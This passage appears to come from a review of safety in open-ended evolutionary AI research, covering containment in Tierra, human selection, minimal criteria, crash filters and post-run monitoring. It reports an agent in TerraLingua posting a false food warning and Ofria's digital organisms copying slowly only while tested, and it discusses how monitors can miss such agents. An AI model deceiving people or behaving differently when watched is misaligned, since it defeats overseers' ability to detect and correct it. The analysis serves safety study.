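This argument is strong for research simulations. Testing whether Ray's program could copy itself would not have revealed that one changed bit could make it a parasite. An agent whose only task was to collect food might never have had the chance to post a false warning about it. But the argument is weaker for systems that people will rely on, because exploration finds behaviour that nobody has thought of, and so nobody has checked it. Without some limit on where to look, much of what it finds may also be useless, as when researchers opened the maze and the robots wandered off.

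Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what they study and share, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best balance between freedom and control.

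### Evolution as an example of a good departure

Much AI safety research rests on the assumption that an agent's goals should match the designer's as closely as possible. The usual warning is a thought experiment in which a very capable machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips, turns the whole planet into them. Ecoffet and colleagues cite biological evolution as a case where a mismatch turned out well. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but humans used the reasoning ability they evolved to question their desires and pursue other things, such as justice, art and the welfare of strangers. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would eliminate most of these pursuits as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans departed from what evolution selected for.

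The example shows that departing from the incentive can be good. It also shows that an incentive can produce something valuable that isn't part of it, since "survive and reproduce" doesn't include justice. But it gives little reason to expect the same from AI.

One problem is that humans are the agents in this example, so they are judging their own departure from evolution's incentive, and they approve of it. A designer who had wanted as many human descendants as possible would regard birth control as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues avoid this by supposing that the designer wanted beneficial intelligence all along, but the departure brings humans closer to the designer's aim only because of that supposition. With AI, people would be the designers of the machines that develop new goals.

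The human example is also a single case, and not all of it is encouraging. Humans used the same abilities to invent slavery and nuclear weapons, neither of which evolution had selected for directly. Some human values also depart little from what evolution selected for. Love for one's children, for example, probably became common because it helped children survive.

Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on whether evolved agents come to share human values or respect human interests. They suggest studying how human morality evolved and how likely that was. They add that if there are objective moral truths, capable agents might discover them by reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, and an agent could know them without acting on them.

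### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Containment is the oldest safeguard. In Tierra, Ray ran his programs on a virtual computer with its own machine language, so the real machine handled them only as data. Self-copying code that mutates could have become a computer virus that was very hard to eradicate if it ran directly on a real processor. The virtual computer also allowed evolution to work, without limiting the programs' creativity. A random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it, so Ray designed his language to tolerate changes better.

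Open-endedness and safety may conflict as agents become more useful. In TerraLingua, notes change only what agents read on the grid. The researchers want to make the world more open-ended by letting future agents build tools and write code that alters it. Each of these abilities would give the agents more to discover, but would also increase the range of behaviour that designers have to contain.

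A second safeguard is human selection. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which candidates reproduce, change the incentives during a search, or stop a dangerous agent. In an experiment they cite, human choices made novelty search more efficient, but it is still unknown whether such choices also make the results safer. The tame foxes suggest that breeders can shape what evolution has already produced. However, people can inspect only a few candidates, and a model of their preferences used in their place may make the same mistakes as the reward models used to monitor robots.

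Designers can also set a minimal criterion, a condition that every candidate has to meet before it can reproduce. A robot might have to avoid hitting walls but could otherwise do anything. This leaves much more freedom than a target does. But a criterion excludes only the hazards someone has listed, and a robot has to run before anyone can see whether it meets the criterion, so it may hit a wall during the test.

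Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose the harder test of finding as many new behaviours as possible without ever running a controller that crashes. This requires predicting which controllers will crash. If 5% of 10,000 new controllers would crash and a filter catches 95% of those, the robot will still crash 25 times. The filter may do worse in practice, because it learns from known behaviour, while novelty search favours behaviour unlike anything known.

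Monitoring has a similar limitation. The AI Anthropologist can sort through far more records than a person could, and the false food warning was easy to recognise as deception because the agent had written down its reasons. But the system reads the records only after a run ends. If it could remove agents during the run, those it happened to miss would survive and multiply, much as Ofria's digital organisms did when they copied slowly only during his test. TerraLingua's researchers keep the observer separate partly for this reason. Researchers could also look inside the agents, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that existing methods suit familiar kinds of neural network, and an open-ended search might produce unfamiliar ones.

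Auber offers no technical safeguard, but argues that participants should at least be able to see a hierarchy so that they can contest it. This calls for caution, because showing everyone the ranking in his fourth phase also gave agents a reason to follow the leaders.

None of these works measures how much a safeguard reduces harm. Ecoffet and colleagues describe their suggestions as directions for research and make few confident recommendations. One proposal would test how much of an open-ended search can be predicted. Researchers would run a search, make several copies of it partway through, and continue each copy with different random numbers. Designers could prepare for hazards that kept appearing across the copies, but if the copies soon diverged, a safety check on one would reveal little about the others. TerraLingua's five runs per version do not provide this test, because they did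 not branch from a shared history.
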